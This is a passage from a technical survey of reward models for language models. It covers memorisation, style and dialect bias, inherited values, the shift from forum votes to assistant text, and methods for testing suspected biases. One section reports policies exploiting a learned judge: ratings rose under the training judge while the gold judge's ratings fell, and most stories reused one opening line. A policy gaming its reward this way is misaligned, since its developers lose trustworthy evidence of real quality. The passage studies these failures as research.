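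There is also reason to doubt that the models learned anything about the second wave as a whole. Each subset left out about a fifth of the users, so a model tested on an unseen member of the wave had usually trained on around 80 others. If the members shared a recognisable pattern of preferences, that training should have helped the model predict the unseen member's choices. The members' high CM suggests that the models had to learn their choices person by person, or even pair by pair.

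Careless rating would produce the same result. If someone clicks at random, no reward model can do better than 50 per cent on his unseen pairs, but after three training passes it may give his recorded choices a probability of 0.9. His CM would then be 0.4, even though he had no preference. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask some of the second-wave users to judge the same responses twice. If they often reversed their judgements, the labels would be mostly noise.

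### Memory spent on clear preferences

Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on PRISM memorised clear preferences more than close ones, although one might expect them to learn general rules for the clear cases and memorise the close ones. The wider the margin between a user's scores for two responses, the higher the probability the models gave to the user's choice after training on that pair. On unseen pairs, the margin made little difference except at the extremes. The researchers call this misallocated memory, since the models lowered their training loss by widening the gap on pairs where the preference was already clear.

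The training method may explain part of this on PRISM. The researchers included the user's margin in the loss, a technique from Llama 2, whose developers found that it helped with clearly different responses and hurt performance on similar ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Community Alignment showed the same pattern with no margins in the loss. But Community Alignment is a less direct confirmation, because its users never scored the responses and the researchers had to estimate the margins from cases where several people had answered the same prompt.

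These pairs were also easy mainly for the users. Someone who scores one response 95 and the other 5 has no difficulty choosing, but such pairs aren't easy for a reward model if it predicts unseen examples of them no better than other unseen pairs. The scores might, for example, reflect a strong opinion that the text doesn't reveal. Memorising them would still be useless for predicting other people's choices, but the model wouldn't be memorising choices it could already predict.

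The remaining results look more like the effect of shortcuts. The reward models predicted choices well on unseen pairs when the user preferred the longer, more complex response or the one that complied with the request. They had to memorise choices that favoured shorter responses or refusals and, on PRISM, responses in languages other than English. Length and compliance had a weaker influence after training on a pair than before, so the models learned something about the individual exceptions but kept the general preference.

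### Similarity to a model's style

PRISM records which model wrote each response, but a reward model might also favour text that merely resembles a certain model's writing. Fein and colleagues measured this with ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For a given response y to a prompt x, each model m gets

s(m) = log P(m)(y given x) / number of bytes in y

where P(m) is the probability that model m assigns to the response. Dividing by bytes makes responses of different lengths and models with different tokens comparable. Plain, common phrasing is probable under every model, so the researchers subtract the median of s for the other nine:

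Δ(m) = s(m) − median of s for the other models

Suppose model m is Qwen 2.5. If it gives a response a log-probability of −0.20 per byte and the median for the other models is −0.24, Δ is 0.04, so the response is more typical of Qwen 2.5 than of the rest. The researchers calculated Δ for 4,800 responses by 24 language models, then measured its Spearman correlation with the scores of five reward models. A positive correlation means the reward model tends to give higher scores to text that resembles model m's writing.

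The correlations were weak on average, with mean absolute values between 0.08 and 0.12, but they were stronger for some models. The table shows four of the ten. The column headings give each reward model's developer and the family and size of its base model, the language model its developers started from. DeBERTa is the oldest of the five.

| Style of | AllenAI, Llama 8B | Skywork, Llama 8B | Skywork, Qwen 8B | Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | DeBERTa |
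|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |

All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen 2.5 7B. Four of them favoured the style of Llama 3.1, and the results for Llama 2 and Gemma 2 varied between reward models. The correlations for the smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B were all negative, so the preference doesn't extend to the whole Qwen family. Small models assign relatively high probability to simple text and larger ones are better at predicting complex text, so part of the effect may come from the quality or complexity of the responses. This can't explain all of it, because Gemma 2 9B is larger than both favoured models and its correlations were near or below zero.

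The reward models also didn't consistently prefer the style of their own base model. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of 0.06 with the style of Qwen3 8B and 0.17 with that of Llama 3.1. The three Skywork models have different base models but the same training procedure, and all three favoured text typical of Qwen 2.5 7B most and gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2. This suggests that something in the training, most likely the preference data, caused these preferences. Fein and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned them from the models that wrote or annotated much of the training data, but they didn't test this by changing the data.

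Pooling all 4,800 scores is a weakness of the measure. Because scores aren't comparable across prompts, a reward model may score answers to some kinds of question higher than others for no meaningful reason. If those answers also happen to be more predictable to Qwen 2.5, score and predictability will correlate even if the reward model never favours Qwen's style among answers to the same prompt. For length, Fein and colleagues found that the mean absolute correlation with score on one set of prompts was 0.316 across all responses, but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. They don't report the same comparison for style.

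### Judging African American Language

A reward model may also be less accurate on varieties of English that its training data rarely contains. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rejected Dialects* for African American Language, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They compared it with what they call White Mainstream English, more often called Standard American English.

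The researchers removed the programming questions from RewardBench, which left 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A program then translated all the text into African American Language in two steps. The first applied ten grammatical rules, such as leaving out "is" where the language allows it, and the second applied ten rules that change spelling to reflect pronunciation. Speakers of African American Language had checked the rules in earlier work. Judges of the spelling rules gave the translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

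All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated pairs. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?". The reward model correctly scored the refusal higher in the original pair, but scored the response that gave out a PIN higher in the translated pair.

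Both responses in a translated pair are in African American Language, so a fixed penalty for the dialect would cancel out. The drop in accuracy therefore means the models became worse at telling good answers from bad ones. To test whether the models also penalized the dialect, Mire and colleagues compared the scores of each response before and after translation. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations of the difference between the two scores. They scored mainstream responses higher even when the prompt was in African American Language, so a policy trained on their scores would learn to answer speakers of the dialect in the mainstream variety.

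This second result did not hold for text written by people. Human translators wrote mainstream versions of 2,365 texts in African American Language, mostly tweets. Six reward models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the originals higher, and two showed no clear preference. The tweets are an imperfect test because they came without prompts and look little like chatbot answers. But given the contrast, the earlier scores may partly reflect unnatural spelling in the machine translations. Scoring texts with a similar number of spelling changes that don't belong to any dialect would show how much of the effect comes from the translation itself.

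Mire and colleagues used a dialect classifier to show that African American Language is rare in preference datasets, which they call a plausible but partial explanation for the drop in accuracy. It may also be rare in the much larger collections of text used to train the base models, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two shortages.

Two of the 17 models, FsfairX and OffsetBias, give some evidence of the effect of preference data, because OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on such data. The extra training raised accuracy on the original pairs from 83 to 88 per cent, but on the translated pairs only from about 81 to 83 per cent, so the gap grew from 2 points to 5. On the human-written texts, the preference for mainstream English also rose, from 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations. Preference data can therefore widen such a gap even if it contains nothing hostile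 to the dialect, by teaching a model more about one variety than the other. These are rounded figures for a single pair of models, and they don't show where the original gap of 2 points came from.

### The same data on different base models

To check whether the data is responsible for a preference, researchers can train reward models on the same data but from different base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, after noticing a pattern in ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. When scoring every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama models tended to favour words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma models tended to favour words about relationships, such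 as "love" and "friends". Psychologists call these two groups of values agency and communion, respectively.

The base models showed the same difference before any preference training, with Llama giving relatively higher probabilities to the agency words and Gemma to the communion words. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. The difference was largest early in training. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Because both reward models trained on the same pairs, the remaining difference can't have come from the data.

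Training on more preference data reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models. The researchers varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000 and estimate that offsetting the difference takes about 100,000 or more. The choice between two preference datasets had little effect. Many rated datasets, including PRISM and HelpSteer2-Preference, are smaller than this estimate. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and the Gemma models after 100,000 pairs. Another pair of reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

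Questions about the greatest thing ever are well suited to revealing preferences that a reward model inherits from its base model. Few comparison pairs bear on whether love is better than freedom, so training puts little pressure on the inherited preference. The data has far more influence on a feature that differs in nearly every pair, such as length. An inherited preference is therefore most likely to survive where few or no training pairs bear on it, or where those that do are evenly balanced. African American Language may be such a case. Training the same base model with and without added pairs in the dialect, then repeating this with other base models, would settle the question.

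Inherited preferences could also affect what Verhoeven and colleagues measured. Their reward models all started from the same base model, so CM correctly measures how much training on a user's pairs changed the prediction. But the base model affects which choices need memorising. If Llama 3.2 already favoured long answers, for instance, the reward models would have to memorise choices of short answers even if the rest of the dataset was neutral about length.

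The same explanation may apply to the reward models trained on Skywork data that came to favour long answers without a matching preference in the labels. Christian and colleagues show that a reward model can inherit a preference from its base model, but their test used single words, so it can't show whether a preference for long answers is inherited too.

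## Forum text in training, assistant text in evaluation

Developers who train a reward model on forum votes usually want it to score chatbot answers written for people who have never visited the forum. The model may score these answers less accurately than new forum replies, and the remedy depends on what has changed between training and evaluation.

### New prompts, new writers and new judges

A labelled comparison starts with a prompt. Two responses follow, and a judge then chooses between them. The probability of the comparison is therefore a product of three factors:

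P(prompt) × P(two responses, given the prompt) × P(choice, given the prompt and the responses)

The prompts, the writers and the judges can each change independently. The prompts change if a reward model trained on baking questions scores answers about tax. The writers change if a chatbot answers the baking questions instead of the subreddit's members. The judges change if paid annotators choose between the replies instead of the subreddit's voters.

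New prompts and writers don't change which response the judges would prefer in a given pair, so a reward model that predicted the voters' choices for every possible text would remain accurate. Real reward models lose accuracy because they learned from a limited range of text and relied on features that predict less well outside it. When the judges change, the right choice changes too, and even a perfect model of the original voters would make mistakes. Nobody can detect this change from unlabelled text, because only the choices differ.

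Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested new prompts and new writers separately while keeping the judges the same. For new prompts, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same annotators. For new writers, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on answers that two versions of Llama 3 8B wrote to prompts from the same dataset. GPT-4 judged the responses in both training and testing. The separation isn't complete, because summaries of news articles also read differently from summaries of Reddit posts.

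One study compared ordinary reward models with the implicit reward of a policy trained by DPO, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before. On held-out pairs from the training source, the two were about equally accurate, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On datasets from other sources, it was ahead in over 90 per cent. Accuracy on familiar text therefore didn't predict which kind of model would be more accurate on unfamiliar text. The implicit reward also did worse when only the prompts or only the writers changed.

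Moving from forum votes to a chatbot evaluation usually changes the prompts, the writers and the judges at once, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which change caused it.

### How forum replies differ from assistant answers

The HC3 dataset contains answers by people and by ChatGPT to the same questions. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks whether to avoid credit cards to improve a debt-to-income ratio. The human answer immediately suggests paying the card off on the 6th if the statement closes on the 7th. ChatGPT's answer says that avoiding credit cards can be a good idea and then defines the ratio. The paper also reports that text from language models often lacks humour and sarcasm, and that its structure differs from that of human writing.

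An assistant also usually gives the only reply, so it has no earlier comment to agree with or correct, and it has to answer the whole question. A forum member can post a single line or a link because other replies cover the rest. An assistant has never baked bread, so a remark that its own loaf came out dense last winter would be invented. Markdown use depends on the site as well as the writer, since a Stack Exchange answer may be full of code blocks while a joke on Reddit has no formatting. Assistant answers may be longer or shorter than forum replies, so developers have to measure these differences for their own forum and assistant.

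Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, measured how much a change of register can matter. They had a language model rewrite training comments from three subreddits in SHP in formal English, keeping the labels from the votes. They then trained reward models on either the formal or the original versions and tested them on original comments, with their slang and spelling mistakes.

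| Subreddit | Accuracy after training on formal versions (%) | Accuracy after training on original comments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| legaladvice | 71 | 77 |
| askscience | 63 | 67 |
| explainlikeimfive | 67 | 74 |

The reward models lost between 4 and 7 points even though the subject matter and the voters stayed the same. Register may not account for the whole loss. If the rewriting removed a joke that had earned a comment its votes, the formal version kept a label that depended on the missing joke. The experiment also tested only the shift from formal text to forum text, and the loss in the other direction could differ.

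### Features that are absent, constant or out of range

A reward model ranks two responses by the difference between their scores, so a feature that neither response contains has no effect on the ranking. Even a large bonus from the baking model for mentioning Kevin, the sourdough starter, does no harm as long as no assistant mentions him. A feature that is the same in every response has no effect either. If every answer ends with the same offer of further help, the offer adds the same amount to both scores and leaves the difference unchanged.

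If all the new responses had the same style, the model in the earlier two-feature example would therefore match the accuracy of one that uses content alone. This would be higher than the 67.3 per cent it gets when style varies without predicting the label.

A feature shared by all of an assistant's answers cancels exactly in comparisons between them only if the score is a sum of separate contributions. In a neural network, one feature can change the effect of another. A reward model might, for example, respond less to a good explanation when headings surround it, because the two rarely appeared together in its training data. A shared feature also matters when developers discard answers below a fixed score or compare an assistant's answer with a forum reply that lacks the feature.

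A feature that is absent from assistant text may appear once a policy trains against the reward model. If one of the policy's samples happens to mention Kevin, it gets a higher score, and the next training step makes such mentions slightly more likely.

Third, a feature may take values far outside its training range. Suppose differences in style vary three times as much in the new text as in the training text and no longer predict the label. The accuracy of the two-feature model then falls to 60.9 per cent, because style now influences the ranking more than content does. This calculation assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate outside the training range, which training doesn't guarantee. For example, votes on replies of 30 to 180 words don't determine whether the score should rise, fall or level off between 600 and 1,200 words.

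### Model-written text scored above human text

Chatbots are trained to produce text that earns a high reward, so their text should contain more of the features that earn one than text by people does. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) used this idea in *ReMoDetect* to detect model-written text. They used an existing reward model with about 500 million parameters to score stories that people and GPT-4 wrote from prompts on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. A random GPT-4 story scored higher than a random human story 92.8 per cent of the time.

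Lee and colleagues compare this to a Go program that surpasses human experts after training to maximise its reward. But a Go program is rewarded for winning, which is the actual goal, while a reward model's score only predicts what people would prefer. The reward model's ranking of the stories therefore doesn't show which ones readers would have liked more.

The researchers then widened the gap by training the reward model further on HC3, with ChatGPT's answers marked as preferred to people's. They also had Llama 3 70B rephrase half of each human text and ranked these mixtures between the human and ChatGPT versions. The resulting detector scored 98.8 per cent on the GPT-4 stories. It averaged 98.6 per cent across three kinds of text by Claude 3 Opus, which hadn't written any of the training text, but scored only 74.5 per cent on news text by Gemini Pro. Chatbots from different developers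 therefore have enough in common for a reward model to learn one preference that favours most of them.

A later detector, described in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026), derives an implicit reward from a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so it needs no separately trained reward model. It treats a higher reward as a sign that a language model wrote the text.

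Showing that these scores are wrong takes a judgement of which text is better, which detection alone doesn't provide. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides such judgements for 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. Language models proposed most of the rankings, and people checked them or ranked the stories themselves when the models disagreed strongly. Guessing would pick the preferred story 25 per cent of the time. The eight existing reward models tested picked it between 14.9 and 49.7 per cent of the time, and four did worse than chance.

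These models did considerably worse when a person had written the preferred story and language models had written the rejected ones than when language models had written all four. Xia and colleagues conclude that reward models tend to favour model-written stories. In the mixed groups, however, the human story is always the preferred one, so the test can detect a reward model that overrates model-written text but not one that overrates human text.

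The researchers first trained their own reward model to prefer human stories to model-written ones. Training converged quickly and gave poor results, which they attribute to the large gap in quality and to surface differences between the two kinds of story. They therefore had two language models continue the same story, showed the human continuation to only one of them, and marked that model's version as preferred. Surface traits that both continuations shared then couldn't predict the label.

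However, about 30,000 of their 100,000 training pairs match a human story with a deliberately flawed rewrite by a language model, and the human story is always labelled as preferred. Their best model reached 75 per cent on the benchmark and also did better when the preferred story was human-written, but part of that improvement may come from a new preference for human writing regardless of quality.

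Reward models also differ in which language models they favour. *RewardBench 2* (2025) scored responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or its family, slightly higher than other reward models did. This is compatible with *One Bias After Another*, which found that reward models don't consistently prefer the style of their own base model. A reward model built on Qwen can rank Qwen's answers higher than a Llama-based reward model does and still rank Llama's answers first. But if a developer uses it to compare Qwen with Llama, Qwen may have a small advantage unrelated to the quality of its answers.

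### Reward models trained on votes for Reddit stories

Creative writing allows a more direct test of how useful votes on human text are for judging model-written text, because a chatbot can answer the same prompts as the forum's members. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories from the WritingPrompts forum. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes, required a clear difference in votes, and applied SHP's rule that the winning story must be the later one. The longer story won in 65 per cent of these pairs. They then discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, including among pairs with similar differences in length. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later.

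The best reward model trained on these pairs agreed with the votes in 78 per cent of test pairs, compared with 73 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model without such training. The choice of pairs mattered more than their number. A small reward model trained on a much larger set without the rule about posting time levelled off at 65 per cent. It reached 70 per cent with the timing rule but no balancing for length, though it strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

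Some of the gain from the timing rule may come from the artefact described for SHP, since the test pairs follow the same rule. Balancing removes length as a clue to which response was posted later, but not any other clues.

To test the reward model on new writers, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model ranked them, and 46 crowd-workers compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked one. The researchers report that the workers' preferences consistently matched the ranking. Because the workers weren't Reddit voters, the experiment tested the model with new judges as well as new writers, though the prompts were still familiar. But the best and worst of 64 stories usually differ greatly in quality, so a reward model could match the workers' preferences by recognising the weakest stories, even if it ranked the rest by style.

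The stories in this test came from models that had never trained on the reward model's scores. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) examined what happens when models do train on a reward model's judgements. Its reward models are generative, which means they read two stories and write which one is better instead of scoring each. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned from 21,000 LitBench pairs and agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. It then served as the "gold" judge, labelling further pairs of human stories to train smaller judges. Each smaller judge trained a policy, which wrote two stories per prompt and learned to write more like the one the judge chose.

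Some of the smaller judges answered immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reversal can't be attributed to the reasoning itself.

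Between training steps 320 and 460, one policy's Elo rating from the reasoning judge that was training it rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one in a direct comparison, so the gold judge's ratings imply that the earlier stories would have beaten the later ones about 85 per cent of the time.

A high gold rating can also hide a defect. In one of the more successful runs, 94 per cent of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. The judge compares two stories written for the same prompt, so an opening line they share, like any other shared feature, does not affect its choice. Training then does not discourage the policy from using the line everywhere, although anyone who read ten of the stories would notice the repetition.

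No people rated any of these stories. Raychev and colleagues stress that the gold judge agrees with votes on human stories, but that this doesn't establish that its preferences are reliable on text from a trained policy. They also asked another, larger language model to compare the best stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the stories from training with the judges that answered immediately in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking. The experiment shows that learned judges can disagree on model-written text, but it can't show whether any of the policies became better writers.

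### When the evaluation has its own taste in style

A reward model can also score lower because the new judges have different tastes. Suppose the judges in a test choose the longer answer over the sounder one in 20 of 100 pairs, and the sounder one in the rest. A reward model that always picks the sounder answer scores 80 per cent. A worse model that picks the longer answer in those 20 pairs and the sounder one in the rest scores 100 per cent.

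In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with a method called style control. For each test pair, they first calculated the difference between the reward model's scores:

D = r(A) − r(B)

They then measured four style features of each response: its length in tokens and its numbers of Markdown lists, headings and bold passages. For each feature z, the difference is relative to the total:

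Z = (z(A) − z(B)) / (z(A) + z(B))

If A has 300 tokens and B has 100, for instance, Z is 0.5 for length. If they have 900 and 700, it is only 0.125. After normalising these values, the researchers combined them with the score difference:

R = αD + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + β₃Z₃ + β₄Z₄

The logistic function turns R into a predicted probability that the judges prefer A. A regression chooses α and the four β weights to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Without style control, the β weights are fixed at zero. If fitting them greatly improves the predictions, the judges' choices depend on style in a way that the reward model's scores don't.

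Wang and colleagues applied this to three sets of judgements. The results hardly changed for HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed detailed guidelines. They changed substantially for Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4 labels, and the effect grew with more training data and larger reward models. One would expect this if WorldPM became more neutral about style while the Arena voters and GPT-4 did not. With style control, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it still did slightly worse.

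The β weights depend on both the judges' preferences and the reward model's scores. If the scores already fully reflect the judges' preference for long answers, the β weight for length can be close to zero. The stable results for HelpSteer2 could therefore mean that its annotators ignored style, that style affected their judgments about as much as it affected WorldPM's scores, or that the responses in each pair differed little in style.

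The regression can also remove some real quality. If longer answers contain useful detail that the reward model fails to detect, the judges' choices will follow length more closely than the model's scores do, and the regression will attribute the difference to style. Style also doesn't explain everything in these results, since more training data didn't improve predictions of subjective preferences even with style control. Wang and colleagues leave the reason open.

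The choice of evaluation can greatly affect when a reward model appears to stop improving. Wang and colleagues used two benchmarks with language models as judges to evaluate the responses that WorldPM picked in the best-of-256 test described earlier. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving until it had seen about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is told only to choose the output that people would prefer, the model's results peaked at 600,000 pairs. Without a correction for length, AlpacaEval scores closely followed the length of the chosen responses, which fell during training.

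Correcting for length can change which of two reward models looks better. Wang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter reward models on the same 800,000 ordinary preference pairs, after first training one of them on the forum votes. Responses chosen by the forum-trained model scored 51.0 on AlpacaEval, compared with 53.2 for the other model. With AlpacaEval's length correction, the scores were almost equal, at 46.3 and 46.2. For the 72-billion-parameter versions, the correction had the opposite effect, turning the forum-trained model's lead of 0.8 points into a deficit of 1.4.

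### Making two kinds of text indistinguishable

Wu and Choudhury's method, Domain Invariant Alignment for Language (DIAL), addresses changes in the prompts and writers. It uses labelled pairs from a source, such as a forum, and unlabelled responses from a target, such as an assistant. DIAL trains the reward model to form similar internal representations of the two kinds of text. The features that separate good from bad responses in the source should then also do so in the target.

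DIAL adds two parts to a language model. The reward head turns the representation of a response into a score, as in any reward model. The critic, a small network, gives each representation a number, d, that should be high for source text and low for target text. Each training step has three parts:

1. The critic changes to increase the average of d on source text minus its average on target text. A penalty stops it from simply making its output steeper and steeper.
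2. The language model changes its representations to reduce that difference, while the critic stays fixed.
3. The language model and the reward head lower the Bradley–Terry loss on the labelled source pairs.

With a well-trained critic, the difference in the first step approximates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. If it reaches zero, the critic can no longer distinguish source from target.

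Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on a model with 2 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on the target text in three of their experiments, for a reward model trained only on source labels, for DIAL, and for a reward model trained on target labels.

| Source and target | Source labels only (%) | DIAL (%) | Target labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments in English; translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62 | 66 | 66 |
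| Formal versions of Reddit comments; original comments | 67 | 70 | 73 |
| Ten labelled safety examples; the full safety dataset | 84 | 92 | 100 |

In the fourth experiment, where length and complexity changed most, the reward model was trained on graded fragments of student essays (about 10 to 100 words) and then scored whole essays (200 to 600 words). DIAL raised the rank correlation with human grades from 0.51 to 0.56, only about a seventh of the way to the 0.86 achieved by training on graded essays. A simpler method that also trained the model to predict the text of preferred source responses did as well as DIAL.

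The researchers also used DIAL during reinforcement learning. After each round of training, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses, which served as the target. On prompts that the policy should either answer or refuse, the policy improved faster than it did with a fixed reward model. This approach addresses the change in the policy's responses that training itself causes, but the test used a task where the right behaviour is unusually clear.

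Their theory explains what matching requires. If K limits how fast the reward model's score can change and W is the Wasserstein distance between source and target, the bound is

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × W

Both errors in the theorem are measured against the same true reward. If the assistant's judges and the forum's voters have different preferences, a reward model can have W = 0 and few errors on the source, and still be wrong about most of the judges' preferences.

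Even with the same judges, the bound doesn't hold exactly as stated, because W compares single responses while the error depends on how they are paired. Suppose four answers to one prompt have true rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a reward model scores them 2, 4, 1 and 3. If the source pairs the first with the third and the second with the fourth, the model ranks both pairs correctly. If the target pairs the first with the second and the third with the fourth, it ranks both wrongly. The same four answers appear in both sets, so W is zero. The bound is useful only if preferred target responses match preferred source responses, which unlabelled data can't guarantee.

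Matching can also discard real differences in quality if good answers are more common in one set than in the other. Suppose 40 per cent of forum replies are sound, compared with 80 per cent of the assistant's answers. A perfect match puts the same share of each set in every region of the model's representation. Only 40 per cent of the assistant's answers can then share a region with the sound forum replies, so half of its sound answers are grouped with flawed forum replies. The critic can't prevent this, because it has no information about quality and is trained to detect any average difference between the sets so that it can be removed.

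The experiments in the table largely avoid this problem because the share of good responses should be similar in both sets. The translations and formal versions come from the same kinds of Reddit comments as the text they are compared with, and the ten safety examples come from the same dataset as the target. There is no similar reason to expect forum replies and assistant answers to have the same share of good responses.

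Wu and Choudhury describe another failure, in a task where the model picks the odd one out from a list of foods. The odd one is a vegetable among fruits in the source lists and a fruit among vegetables in the target lists. The model can make the two kinds of list look alike and still learn to pick whatever isn't a fruit, which is always right on the source and always wrong on the target. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied target data, so that no rule about a particular category fits all of it. For an assistant, that would mean including answers of different lengths, formats and quality.

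## Testing a reward model for a suspected feature

When a developer suspects that a reward model favours a particular feature, such as length, the quickest tests compare existing scores and labels, but their results are easy to misread. Stronger tests change the feature itself or remove a whole source of text from the training data.

### Comparing average scores

The simplest test compares the average scores of responses with and without the feature. Suppose three reward models score the same 100 answers, 50 long and 50 short. Forty of the long answers are correct, but only 20 of the short ones are.

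Model A gives one point for a correct answer, regardless of length. Its average is 0.8 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones, a difference of 0.4. Model B gives every long answer 0.4 points and every short one 0, regardless of correctness, so its difference is also 0.4. The test can't distinguish a model that rewards correctness from one that rewards only length. Model C gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.4 for a long one. Its average is 0.4 for both long and short answers, so the test shows no difference, even though length changes the score of every long answer.

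Looking at correct and incorrect answers separately would distinguish the three models, but only because correctness is the only other property in the example and we know its value for every answer. Real answers differ in many properties that nobody has measured, and this method can't account for them. Style-control regression has the same limitation.

The result also depends on which texts the developer uses. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) tested a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because a sentiment classifier should ignore length. The study selected film reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated. The difference in average score between long and short reviews changed sharply, although the classifier stayed the same.

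### A classifier that uses only style

A style-only baseline measures how well surface features predict the labels. The developer measures features such as length, lists and exclamation marks in both responses of each pair, trains a simple classifier on the differences, and tests it on new pairs.

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) includes a one-feature baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, prefers the longer response. It agreed with voters 59.8 per cent of the time on hard prompts from Chatbot Arena. The best dedicated reward model on the list reached 66.6 per cent, and five others, including one with 340 billion parameters, did worse than the baseline. The baseline's accuracy was only 46 per cent on questions with checkable answers and 31 per cent on coding problems. Agreement with voters of 60 per cent is therefore little evidence that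 a reward model can judge an answer.

The baseline describes the data, not the reward model. A reward model can rely on length even when the baseline is low, as the WebGPT results showed, and a high baseline doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

A developer can learn more by testing the reward model separately on pairs where a style rule picks the preferred response and pairs where it picks the other one. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) did this with RewardBench pairs in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The reward model FsfairX was right on 95.1 per cent of pairs where the preferred response was longer and 77.9 per cent of those where it was shorter. As with WorldPM, the second group may simply be harder. But GRM, a smaller reward model with similar overall accuracy, scored 89.9 and 89.3 per cent on the same two groups, so difficulty is unlikely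 to explain the whole gap, and FsfairX probably relies on length.

The result for exclamation marks is less convincing. FsfairX scored 90.8 per cent when the preferred response had more of them and 71.1 per cent when it had fewer, which looks like a strong bias towards exclamation marks. However, GRM and a third reward model also scored lower on the second group, by 9 and 7 points. In Zhang and colleagues' test, FsfairX usually chose the version without exclamation marks, so it seems to be biased against them, the opposite of what the split by label suggested.

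### Changing the feature and nothing else

Zhang and colleagues tested for a suspected feature with counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that feature. If the versions differ in nothing else, any difference in score comes from that feature.

Markdown is one of the easier features to isolate. Sun and colleagues had a language model strip the markup from 500 responses, used a program to check that no markup remained, and inspected 50 pairs by hand.

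Most features need more rewriting than this, and the extra rewriting introduces changes that weren't requested. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared two rewrites for this reason. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, even when told to change only the chosen feature.

To show how much this matters, they chose a feature that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to switch whether it started with a vowel, and rewrote the result to switch it back. The table gives FsfairX's scores for two of the reviews.

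| Original review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has errors | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, has no added errors | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the original first review with its first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The two rewrites have the same score because neither contains the original's errors.

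RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, therefore never uses the original's score. Let w be 1 if the original y has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of y that has the feature, Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it, and R the reward model's score. For each response, RATE calculates

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if w = 1

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if w = 0

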